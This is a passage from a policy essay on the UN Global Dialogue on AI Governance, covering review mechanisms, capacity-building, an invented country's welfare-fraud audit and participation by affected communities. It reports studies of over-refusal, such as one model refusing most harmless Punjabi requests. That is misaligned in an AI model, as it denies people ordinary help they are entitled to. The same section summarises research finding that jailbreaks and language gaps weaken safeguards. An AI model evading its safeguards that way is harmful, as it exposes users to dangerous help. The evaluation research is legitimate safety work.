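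Marenia's next review is in 2033. By then its hospitals have changed chatbots twice, so delegates spend part of the session on recommendations about systems nobody uses any more.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Reviewers judge a country's human rights record against agreed standards, including the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the treaties the country has ratified and any promises it has made. AI governance has no comparable set of obligations that nearly every country accepts. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics comes closest, but it is not binding.

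An AI review could instead judge governments and organisations against their own promises. The AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub, a UN website for voluntary initiatives, showcased more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives at the Geneva session. The review could ask each contributor a year later what it had done. This would need no new standard, though it might encourage contributors to promise less.

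For many harms, there is also little need for a separate AI review. If a welfare system discriminates against a minority, existing human rights treaties apply, and governments can already raise the case in the Universal Periodic Review. The Council is consulting governments and others on the next cycle and must decide by its 64th session, in early 2027, when that cycle will start. Groups that want more scrutiny of AI could ask for it in those consultations. The existing review is much less suited to matters such as testing frontier models or making national rules compatible.

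Five years is also a long time in AI. A country reviewed at the end of 2021 would have answered questions about AI before ChatGPT existed, and its next review would be about now. Yearly written updates on a few questions would be more useful, but they would heavily burden small governments that already report to many UN bodies.

Time is the most obvious practical obstacle. The Human Rights Council's review group reviews about 42 countries a year, in three sessions of about two weeks each. The Dialogue has at most two days, or 12 hours at the UN's usual two three-hour meetings a day. That would be enough for three full reviews if delegates did nothing else, and at that rate a single cycle of 193 countries would take 64 years.

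The UN has a gentler procedure that might suit AI better at first. Since 2016, governments at a yearly forum in New York have presented voluntary national reviews of their progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. They choose when to report, and other governments may ask questions but make no formal recommendations. Volunteers show themselves in a good light, which an official summary of stakeholder evidence would help to correct. Such reports would fit the Dialogue's purpose, since the UN General Assembly has already tied it to the same goals.

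### What resolution 79/325 allows

The Dialogue has no power to set up formal working groups. The resolution allows the Scientific Panel "to establish working groups as needed" but contains no such clause for the Dialogue, which it describes as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons. Since the drafters wrote this power in for the Panel alone, it would be hard to argue that the Dialogue has it by implication.

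The General Assembly could give it that power. Under Article 22 of the UN Charter, the Assembly can create whatever subsidiary bodies it needs, and it could do so in a new resolution before the review of the Global Digital Compact. Nothing in the current text forbids informal work between sessions either. Several groups could start a workstream, with different limits:

| Who could start it | What they could do | Main limit |
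|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs of the 2027 session | Ask people to prepare a topic and report in New York | No mandate for work after their session |
| Scientific Panel | Set up a group to assess the research on a question | Its reports cannot prescribe policy |
| ITU, UNESCO and other UN agencies | Run projects and report on progress in capacity-building | Their own mandates and budgets |
| Willing governments | Form a group and invite outside experts | It speaks only for its members |
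| General Assembly | Create a permanent body with formal tasks | It needs political support and probably money |

The resolution encourages the agencies to report on "progress and challenges" in international cooperation on AI capacity-building. They could therefore start a reporting cycle on training or access to computing power without a new decision, if they could pay for it themselves.

Geneva also offers a precedent for stewards, since one government and one non-governmental participant co-chaired each of the four thematic discussions there. Similar pairs could lead workstreams, combining a government's staff with an outsider's candour. But the UN gave the Geneva pairs a role only at the meeting, and its account of the results mentions no workstreams of the kind the essay called for.

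Staff would be hard to find without new UN money. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warns that the UN's digital technology office will apparently depend on voluntary funding, including from technology companies. This matters more for reporting than for organising a meeting, because an office that summarises complaints about AI companies should not need those companies' money to pay its staff.

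### Does the Dialogue continue after 2027?

The UN calls the Dialogue a "recurring annual mechanism". On a narrower reading, it has a mandate to meet only once more, because the resolution names venues for just two sessions, Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and leaves a decision about the Dialogue's future to the review of the Compact.

The wording favours the UN's description. The UN General Assembly decided to hold the Dialogue "annually", alternating between Geneva and New York, with no end date, and used the word "initially" for the first two venues. The review clause provides only that the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether the arrangement continues, so the instruction to meet every year would still stand if the Assembly took no decision. The Scientific Panel must also present its annual reports at the Dialogue, and its members' terms run until 2029.

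Still, a third session is not guaranteed. The Assembly has not chosen a conference to host one in 2028, and governments that dislike the Dialogue can try to end it during the review. The review cannot begin before September 2027, although Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the May 2027 session as coinciding with it. The President of the Assembly has appointed the co-chairs in October two years running. If that pattern continues, the co-chairs for 2028 could start work before governments have decided whether to keep the Dialogue.

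For Bąk and colleagues, this leaves little time to act. A workstream that starts after Geneva has only until the review to produce something governments would not want to lose.

### New York University's Roadmap

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, worked out a much more detailed plan six months before the Geneva session. They work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, and Norway funded the brief. Like the essay, it argues against another declaration of principles. It proposes that governments negotiate a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single document with six annexes:

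| Aim | Annexes |
|---|---|
| Managing risks | A common framework for testing frontier models; a declaration on AI and the integrity of public information |
| Sharing the rewards | A framework for access to computing power, data and skills; guidelines for governments' own use of AI |
| Aligning the rules | A mechanism to make national rules compatible; a paper on options for coordinating AI institutions |

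The work would take 24 months. Participants would spend the first six months mapping existing initiatives and settling the structure, and political agreement on that structure would come at Geneva. For the next twelve months, they would discuss each topic in detail, using technical briefs from the Scientific Panel. In the last six months, governments would negotiate a draft and send the final text to the General Assembly. Counting from January 2026, when the brief appeared, the last phase would run from July 2027 to January 2028, which fits well with the timing of the Compact's review.

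The plan has a stronger proposal for using outside evidence than the essay does. People would organise their written submissions around the six annexes, so it would be clear where each one belongs. Rapporteurs would write technical notes for the drafters, and a small group from government, business, universities and civil society would help keep the process open and balanced. A light secretariat would coordinate the work and keep records, and governments would still control the final text.

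The brief is weaker on follow-through. All six annexes, including one called a declaration, are documents or frameworks that a government could adopt without having to report on what it had done. The brief mentions a "light successor mechanism" to continue the work but does not explain it. It is also inconsistent about how much force the Roadmap would have. The declaration would set "enforceable expectations" for governments and online platforms, but in the minimum version of the Roadmap, all six annexes are frameworks without binding obligations.

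Camelli and de Mooij also ask more of the new UN bodies than the resolution allows. They want the Scientific Panel to help develop the testing framework and write briefs on safety thresholds. But setting a threshold for dangerous AI comes close to prescribing policy, which the Panel may not do. The only official opening for negotiation is the 2027 co-chairs' consultations on "common understandings", which could perhaps produce agreement on an outline but hardly on six annexes.

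### Regional hubs, peer networks and ideas from the consultations

After the Geneva session, Aneja and Gupta proposed a "hub-and-spoke" design, with regular regional meetings that would have the authority and money to influence the Dialogue's priorities. This would ease the time problem, since five regions could work in parallel all year. It would also bring discussions closer to where people use the systems, but it would cost more than one meeting in New York.

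Aneja and Gupta have less patience for further discussion than Bąk and colleagues. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from well-documented harms, and to address those harms by moving towards mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits for companies and governments. They acknowledge that the UN lacks the authority to enforce such measures through the Dialogue, so they also suggest giving regulators and civil society practical tools, such as procurement standards and ways to report incidents. National authorities could adopt many of these tools without the UN.

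The World Economic Forum's *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* recommends lasting networks in which countries share experiments and failures as they happen, and trusted channels for use after a safety incident or a breakthrough. The networks would spread information much faster than a yearly report, and officials would probably be more honest about failures in private than at a public review. But outsiders could not tell whether a government had kept its promises, so the networks could not replace public reporting.

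Some people who had sent submissions to the UN supported more continuous work. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a meeting in Geneva straight after the Dialogue. The meeting built on submissions by a network of civil society groups, companies and researchers. Participants wanted to know more about how the UN chooses the agenda and uses the contributions it receives. They also discussed commitments to pursue between sessions, including red lines for AI and a principle that people should be able to control it. López and Tammsaar attended and spoke about turning the Dialogue's momentum into "institutional follow-through". Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* gives a separate set of recommendations for the second session.

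The present rules allow a small version of the essay's first demand. Williams and Cha could choose three topics and ask a government and an outside expert from different regions to lead each one. In May 2027 each pair could publish a few pages on what it had done, whose evidence it had used and why it had set other evidence aside. The common understandings could then include a request that the General Assembly make the arrangement permanent. Until the Assembly did so, the work would depend on donated staff time, and any government could refuse to cooperate.

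## Why does the essay treat capacity-building as the foundation of AI governance?

A rule about AI has no effect until somebody can apply it. Bąk and colleagues therefore object to treating capacity-building as a "secondary developmental concern". They say that parliamentarians, procurement officials and incident responders need training, as well as regulators and judges.

The three authors point to the danger that undetected failures pose to other countries. They also argue that a government without its own experts cannot bargain confidently with the companies that sell it AI, so foreign consultants or the companies themselves may end up shaping its laws.

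The UN usually uses "capacity-building" to cover more than the essay does. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, starts with computing power, data sets, AI models and skills. Most of these are for building and using AI, while nearly everything on the essay's list is for overseeing it. A country could get a new data centre and still have nobody who can investigate a complaint about a chatbot.

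### When a local gap spreads abroad

Bąk and colleagues give three examples of missing capacity: a regulator who cannot evaluate a frontier model, a procurement office that cannot assess bias, and a judge who cannot rule on an automated decision. They call the result a "detection, response and remedy problem for everyone", which is truer of the regulator than of the procurement office or the judge.

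Companies sell the same model in many countries, so a flaw that one regulator finds probably matters to others. Some flaws show up only in certain places. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A regulator in London is unlikely to see that scam first. If nobody in East Africa can trace it to a particular model, the company may not learn that its safeguards failed, and criminals can adapt the method for victims elsewhere.

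Online crime crosses borders easily, and in June 2026 Interpol called for a broader response to rising scams, according to The Star's *More measures needed to strengthen response against cybercrime* (2026). But that does not show how much of the problem comes from a lack of AI expertise.

When a judge cannot assess an automated decision, the harm falls mostly on people in the judge's country. If a family wrongly loses its benefits, for example, people abroad are harmed only when a ruling would have made the company fix a product it also sells to them. A biased system bought by a careless procurement office likewise hurts that country's citizens first.

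Countries also don't all need every kind of expertise. A few good teams can test whether a frontier model helps people make weapons, then share the results with everyone. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess the most capable models. Building 193 separate teams would waste scarce specialists. But only people who know Khmer can properly test whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Khmer.

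The argument can help persuade rich countries to pay because it appeals to their own interests, but it could also distort what they pay for. A donor worried about threats from abroad would fund cybersecurity teams before training for judges. The better reason to train judges is that people in the judges' own countries need a remedy.

### Does expertise bring bargaining power?

Expertise helps a government most before it signs a contract for an AI system, when its engineers can ask for test results, insist on a right to audit the system and make sure the ministry can later change supplier. A ministry without such engineers has to rely on the seller's description of the product.

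But the seller does not have to agree to any of this. The Panel points out that even government experts mostly receive only the test data that developers choose to share. A small country has little bargaining power as a customer, even if its engineers are excellent, so to get better terms it may need to buy jointly with its neighbours or pass a law that requires every supplier to disclose.

The supplier's own government can matter even more. In July 2026, Brookings hosted a discussion of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains. Participants reported that many member countries wanted reassurance about access to American models because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Better-trained officials in those countries could not have prevented the delay.

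*The politics of inevitability* (2026), a commentary on theglobal.blog, describes the choice for states with little capacity as "accept this patron or that one". A government can partly avoid this choice by using models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It can run such a model on its own machines, so sensitive data stays in the country and the producer cannot cut off access. Doing so requires skilled staff, which supports the essay's argument for capacity-building.

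Bąk and colleagues cite no case of consultants or companies writing a country's AI law, but the concern has political support in their region. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI is governed, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). Still, taking foreign advice does not necessarily mean losing sovereignty. Countries have long borrowed from each other's laws, and a government with a few good lawyers and engineers can decide which parts suit it.

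### What one automated decision requires

In Marenia, the invented country discussed earlier, the welfare ministry uses a foreign company's AI system to look for fraud. Suppose the system flags a widow who speaks the smaller of the country's two languages, and the ministry stops her benefits. Three public bodies could have protected her.

Before the ministry bought the system, the procurement office needed someone to test it on old cases in both languages and to write a contract giving the government access to the system's records, a right to independent audits and a way to cancel. Marenia's contract had none of these terms, so the company could later cite trade secrets and refuse to hand over data.

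The regulator needs a legal power to demand records, a secure place to keep them and an analyst who can calculate error rates. Suppose the records cover 100,000 households that speak the main language and 20,000 that speak the smaller one:

| | Main language | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| Households in the records | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Households the system flagged | 1,000 (1%) | 600 (3%) |
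| Flagged households that had committed fraud | 500 | 60 |
| Households wrongly flagged | 500 (0.5%) | 540 (2.7%) |

The system flags speakers of the smaller language three times as often, but they are more than five times as likely to be flagged wrongly. The legal aid group that complained about the system could not have known this, because only the ministry knows what its investigators found.

People can also disagree about the right measure. If investigators had found fraud in 300 of the 600 flagged households, half of the flags would have been correct in each language group. The ministry could then have called the system equally accurate for both, even though speakers of the smaller language would still have been three times as likely to be falsely accused. The law has to specify which kind of fairness counts, and the regulator needs staff who can explain the difference.

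The court needs a record of which version of the system assessed the widow, what information it used and what the official did with the result. It also needs an independent expert whom she does not have to pay. The judge must decide whether the ministry had a good enough reason to stop the payments and whether the widow had a fair chance to object, and can do so without understanding how a neural network works.

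Bąk and colleagues also list several tools without explaining them. In Marenia, they could work like this:

| Tool | What it is | Use in Marenia |
|---|---|---|
| Audit pipeline | A fixed routine for collecting records, testing a system, reporting faults, and testing again after repairs | The regulator repeats the error calculation every six months |
| Harm-mapping system | A shared record of complaints and incidents, sorted by product, place and group affected | Complaints from five towns turn out to concern the same system |
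| Language-specific evaluation | A test that speakers of a language write and mark themselves | Nurses check the hospital chatbot's advice in the smaller language |

The last tool matters because a model that behaves safely in English may not do so in other languages. Questions translated from English can also miss local slang, medicines and scams.

Little of this requires a supercomputer, and a few analysts could do the welfare audit on ordinary computers if they had the records. Small countries could also share staff. The Tech Global Institute, a policy organisation, proposed regional AI audit units and mandatory disclosure of failure rates by language and gender in its submission to the UN, as CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance* reports. With that disclosure, Marenia's procurement office would have seen the problem before buying.

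### How big is the gap?

In 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15 per cent and all other countries together had 10 per cent. The Panel took these figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which gives the American and Chinese shares for the machines in its dataset. The figures therefore do not cover all the world's computing power, and machines unknown to the researchers could change them.

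Other counts show a similar concentration. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China produced 35, and those in all other countries produced 13. Only 32 countries have data centres that can support advanced AI development, according to Oxford researchers cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

These figures are strong evidence about who can build AI but weaker evidence about who can govern it, since a country with no supercomputers can still have good courts. Figures on national AI strategies are slightly better evidence about governance. According to the Secretary-General's report, 59 per cent of UN member states had no such strategy in 2024, including 84 per cent of the least developed countries. But having a strategy is limited evidence too, because many of the countries that had one lacked a clear plan for carrying it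 out.

AI safety institutes are more directly relevant because their staff test models. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian member of the international network of these institutes, and Kenya is the only member from Africa or Latin America. Some countries outside the network are building their own institutes. Malaysia's will do research, test for safety risks and develop standards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The Malaysian government is also preparing an AI Governance Bill that would set up incident reporting, so that officials can look for patterns and improve safeguards.

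The most detailed evidence in the essay's favour comes from a 2025 study by the authors' own organisation, in which Chua and colleagues profiled the ten countries that then belonged to ASEAN, plus Timor-Leste. More than 700 million people live in the region, and the share who use the internet doubled in a decade to over 73 per cent. All the governments recognised that AI was important. They differed in their approach to it, but generally tried to balance safety with support for business.

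Chua and colleagues call the region's diversity a "double-edged sword" for cooperation. They recommend that governments make their approaches compatible without adopting identical rules, and that they work together on training, research and catastrophic risk. They also favour multilingual models and open-source safety tools that suit local cultures.

Sarin contributed to the study, so it is not independent support for the essay. The country profiles summarise the main points from the roundtables and do not cover every policy. Nobody counted how many regulators could test a model or how many judges had heard a case about an automated decision. Those numbers would show the gap much better than figures on computing power.

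### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Southeast Asian governments have created a regional body for some of this work. At its summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN, 2025). The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help countries develop safeguards. It supports two existing groups of ASEAN officials, and the declaration names civil society as a partner.

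Participation is voluntary, and the network cannot bind anyone. The declaration left ministers to settle the network's operating rules and funding. Malaysia, which led the proposal, was to coordinate the next steps and bring a formal plan to ASEAN's digital ministers, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

ASEAN governments have other priorities for AI. In June 2026 Singapore announced that, as ASEAN's chair, it would push for wider use of AI and easier movement of data across borders (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Malaysia has continued to press for safeguards, and in November it called for ASEAN and China to cooperate on AI governance (The Star, 2026, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*).

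A regional network suits the problem well because Thailand and Laos could share a test for scams that cross their border, and one audit team could serve several small countries. But the network's members would have to send it staff and report failures to each other, which a voluntary body can encourage but not require.

### Capacity or safety first?

Brookings saw a split in the UN's consultation, where only governments put capacity-building ahead of safety, and asked participants at its July meeting how global bodies should prioritise the two aims.

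The consultation form probably made the difference look larger than it was. It asked people which themes from the founding resolution were their priorities for urgent action, as shown in the 2026 response by CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI). The resolution lists safety and capacity-building as separate themes, so a proposal to train people to test models could fit under either. The two organisations also asked for dedicated money for capacity-building in the Global Majority. After the Geneva meeting, civil society groups called for capacity development that included technical, institutional and human rights skills, according to GNI.

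Capacity-building and safety mostly support each other under the essay's definition. A regulator who can find dangerous flaws makes AI safer, and safety rules give that regulator something to enforce. The two aims conflict more when capacity-building means more computing power and more capable models. The Panel notes that downloadable models let countries adapt AI to local needs, but the producers cannot monitor misuse and users can remove the safeguards. As these models become more capable, it gets harder to share their benefits without also spreading their dangers.

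The two aims also compete for money and officials' time. A ministry with ten AI specialists can ask them to speed up the use of AI in hospitals or to check the systems hospitals already have. Calling both jobs "capacity-building" hides that choice. The UN could ask donors and governments to report separately on spending for building AI, using it and overseeing it.

### Who will pay?

The High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted its proposed global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The Secretary-General's report on financing, which followed in July 2025, groups countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to the few that develop leading models. Private investors see too little profit in the two lowest tiers, so basic capacity there would have to depend mainly on public budgets, aid and philanthropy.

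The minimum in that report covers computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models. To reach the next tier, a country would also need a plan and a national AI centre to run training and manage shared resources. Most of this would help people use AI. The report also recommends training officials in regulation and human rights, but a fund built around its tiers could easily neglect courts and auditors.

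At India's AI summit in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries get better access to AI (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He described that sum as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India. Divided equally among the 118 countries that had been party to none of the seven major AI initiatives, it would give each about $25 million. That could pay for a small team of regulators for many years, but not for much advanced computing. Pilz and colleagues project that the hardware for the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will cost $200 billion if past trends continue.

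The fund is still a proposal. *Objective 5.9*, in the UN's progress tracker for the Global Digital Compact, lists only one milestone for this work, the 2025 report, which it marks as completed. The UN's account of Geneva records that Guterres "pressed for" the fund and mentions no pledges to it. The fund is also about to lose its most prominent supporter, because Guterres is stepping down after ten years as Secretary-General (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*).

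The Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which links AI centres so that they can share expertise and resources, has made more progress. *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (Zong, 2026) reports that members launched the network in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Dialogue, with nearly 30 centres and organisations from 19 countries. Signatories to its cooperation framework include institutions from Brazil, China, Germany, India, Kenya and Senegal. Later that month, Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute, according to Inter Press Service.

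Those agreements have no published total, so the network is hard to compare with the proposed fund. Its members can lend each other teachers, models or computing time, but they cannot easily pay a Marenian inspector's salary for ten years, and an institution's survival depends on covering costs like that.

### Workshops or institutions?

A weakness of capacity-building programmes is that workshops are much easier to hold than institutions are to build, and attendance is easy to report. AI Safety Asia's own figure of more than 2,000 professionals "engaged" does not show what any of them later did differently. In Marenia, 200 officials completed an AI course, but the data protection office still had nobody who could test a model.

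In an interview published by CGAIG, *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (2026), UN technology adviser Mehdi Snene said that the new network must produce measurable projects and not exist "merely for the sake of networking". The South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries, likewise told the Dialogue that commitments need financing and measurable progress.

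Bąk and colleagues partly answer this objection by including "institutionalized routines" in their list of needs. They could also have proposed a test. Three years after a programme starts, a funder could ask whether the national budget pays for the new posts, whether trained staff are still in them and whether the office has ever made a supplier fix or withdraw a product. A programme that failed on all three would have trained people but built little lasting capacity.

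A funder's influence is harder to guard against. The centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, which has strong support from the city government, led the planning for the Global Network's interim secretariat and drafted its operating rules. According to Zong, the centre aims to contribute "Chinese expertise and Shanghai experience". Western programmes have interests behind them too. Brookings, which co-published the Southeast Asia study, discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its unrestricted donors, and says donations do not influence its findings.

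This complicates the essay's argument about sovereignty, although it doesn't prove that the training is biased. A government that wants to stop relying on foreign consultants may first have to accept foreign trainers, who bring their own ideas about which risks matter and which rules are reasonable. It can limit their influence by using several funders, having local universities write the courses and publishing the teaching materials. Long-term funding controlled by the country would limit it further, but donors usually prefer to fund projects that carry their name.

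## What would it mean to treat affected people's experience as governance knowledge?

Bąk and colleagues think commercial incentives and national-security concerns from a few places also have too much influence on global AI debates. Their third demand is for the Dialogue to treat the expertise and experience of the Global Majority as "governance knowledge". They have in mind gig workers, migrants, people with disabilities, women and girls who face AI-enabled abuse, and researchers who work in local languages, among others.

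The demand combines three claims: affected people have a right to be heard, they know things that experts miss, and their knowledge should shape the categories of risk from the start. Someone could accept one and reject the others. A government might hold a hearing out of respect for people's rights without expecting to learn anything, and a company might pay users to report faults without believing they had a right to be heard.

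### The right to be heard

The right to participate has some basis in law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have joined, lets citizens take part in public affairs directly or through freely chosen representatives. The UN's disability convention requires governments to consult disabled people closely on decisions that concern them. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the Escazú Agreement covers participation in environmental decisions. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, its written submission before the Geneva session, the Global South Alliance (2026) suggests applying that agreement to AI investments such as data centres.

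Governments mainly hold these duties, and mostly owe them to people in their own countries. The duties do not entitle a Kenyan data worker to address the Dialogue or an American company. The moral argument applies more widely, since people who bear the risks of a decision should have some say in it wherever they live. But it would apply even if they knew nothing experts didn't, so it is not evidence that their testimony is reliable.

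### What people close to a system can see

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what affected people may know. Between 2015 and 2019, an automated system estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, and the government then demanded that many of them repay welfare benefits. People with casual jobs could see the mistake because they knew which weeks they had worked. But a royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned of the legal problem before the scheme began, and the government went ahead anyway. Hearing from more people would therefore have helped only if somebody had been obliged to act on what they heard.

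Experts sometimes lack knowledge that local people have. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some local languages, the words for "waters have broken" literally mean "thrown away water". An AI system that translated them word for word could miss a sign that a woman was in labour, while a local midwife would understand at once. Sibande's example was a warning about a possible error, not a documented case.

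### Do safeguards work in every language?

The best evidence comes from languages with little text for training AI models, because developers do most of their safety work in English.

Government AI safety institutes tested this together in early 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they gave two models the same kinds of requests in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. On average, human markers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in all languages were within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models responded acceptably to only about half of these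 attempts.

The institutes also used a third AI model as a marker. Its marks differed from the human markers' on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones, most often because it accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested newer models in ten African languages, among them Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and isiZulu. An AI model invented situations set in each country and wrote harmless and harmful requests to go with them. Native speakers checked the situations, labelled the requests and reviewed the translations. Another AI model marked the answers, and people checked a sample. Some of the scores out of 100 were:

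| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna was almost as safe in the African languages as in English, although OpenAI made both the model and the marker. The gap was much larger for Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model that anyone can download. A clinic with little money is more likely to run a model like that.

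Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. A test that checks only for harmful help would count this as a success, but the same model might be useless to someone with an innocent question. Excessive caution can also make a model less useful. In tests with South Asian languages, *IndicSafe* (2026) found that a Mistral model refused 61.6 per cent of harmless requests in Punjabi.

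*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives a possible explanation, based on measurements inside models. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, harmful requests mostly produced less than a tenth of the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in English. The models seemed to represent what the requests meant without connecting that meaning to their safeguards.

But some models are easier to misuse in English than in languages with little training data. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers in ten languages from 61 set-ups of well-known models. In 22 set-ups, including all 16 that used Grok, the failure rate was highest in English. OpenAI's models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

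Native speakers helped Zhang and colleagues find faults in the test itself. In translation, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and a request about drugging a drink had become one about stealing it. The speakers found notable problems in 11 per cent of 945 requests translated into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They also looked at 30 well-translated requests with unusual results and thought that 12 fitted the local culture badly. But translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the language gaps measured for individual requests.

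These experiments are strong evidence for involving people who know the language, but weaker evidence for the value of lived experience. The speakers took part as researchers, annotators or volunteers, and weren't selected because an AI system had harmed them.

### Harms that benchmarks do not measure

A benchmark usually scores a model's answers to questions, so it cannot show how the company treated the people who helped make the model. In 2023, TIME magazine reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI safety filter. The filter could improve a model's safety score while the labelling harmed the workers.

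Other harms depend on where people use a product. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, warned at the New Delhi launch that a farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. Testing the tool's farming advice would not reveal this harm. To find out whether violence increases, researchers would have to talk to women in households that use the tool, preferably without their husbands present.

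Bąk and colleagues also list weaker community bonds, damage to institutions and loss of public trust, and admit that such harms are "harder to quantify". Surveys and interviews can measure some of them over time, but it is hard to separate AI's effects from those of social media, poverty or bad government. The case for including exploited data workers is much stronger, since pay and medical records can document what happened to them.

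### Who decides what counts as harm?

Officials use categories to decide what to record. If an incident form has no box for harm to data workers, officials may file their complaints under "other", and it will look from the next year's figures as if there is no problem. This is the best reason to involve affected people before the form is designed.

People from poorer countries more often add material to a test than set its rules. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the safety institutes. In the 2025 language test, Kenya's institute marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In a later test of AI agents, it wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought in regional risks. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led that test, and no public record shows Kenya running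 a model. The scoring also used the leaders' tools, and automated marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The records do not show whether Kenya wanted a larger role. There is also no record of Canada, a rich country, running models in the joint tests.

Money is not always what keeps African institutions from leading research. A study led from Barcelona used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and needed only one consumer-grade graphics chip. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions were credited as co-authors for collecting images, but Adan and colleagues found that African institutions neither designed the study nor analysed the results.

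Azime and colleagues drew up risk categories with African conditions in mind. They combined existing lists and company policies with the advice and writings of two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa. This is better than copying an American list, but two experts cannot substitute for the people who use these systems in ten languages.

Separate categories for each place would also make results hard to compare. The Dialogue could keep a short common list and let each region add to it, with a yearly review to decide which additions belong on the common list.

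### The Global South AI Safety Report

Some researchers are collecting this kind of evidence without waiting for the UN. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which launched in New Delhi in February 2026, is preparing a Global South AI Safety Report. The network's founders are research organisations, including Digital Futures Lab and a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate are co-chairs, and the network plans to publish the first edition before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland.

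The report will examine how AI is spreading, sort harms by setting, look for gaps in existing safety frameworks and set out what countries need to make AI safe. It will focus on the conditions in which people use AI. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), the network presented the outline in Geneva on 8 July and asked for comments. It argued that weak institutions make failures harder to detect and that dependence on foreign companies adds risk.

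The network also plans related projects, including a list of gender harms for incident reports, guidelines for government purchasing and an assessment of health information systems. These could make the report more useful to a regulator than another general list of risks. But the work is hard to scale up. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane works on 50 of them.

The report's independence will also need scrutiny. The network has called for independent evaluation in addition to industry self-reporting, but another of its founders, the Global Center on AI Governance, lists Meta and Google among its research partners. This does not show that either company influences the report, but the network could help readers judge by publishing who pays for each chapter and who can change its text.

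### Did the evidence change the conclusions?

Bąk and colleagues want to review the Dialogue's documents to see whether a group's knowledge changed the conclusions, not just whether the UN consulted the group. At a meeting in Geneva after the first session, several civil society organisations said they had had no chance to engage and called some consultations "more monologue than dialogue", according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026).

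The Global South Alliance's submission can show how the test might work. Among many other points, the alliance wrote that labour exploitation in data work was an existing harm that the Dialogue should address. The UN's form allowed 300 words per answer, and the alliance gave no evidence for this point. Suppose staff handled it as follows before the New York session:

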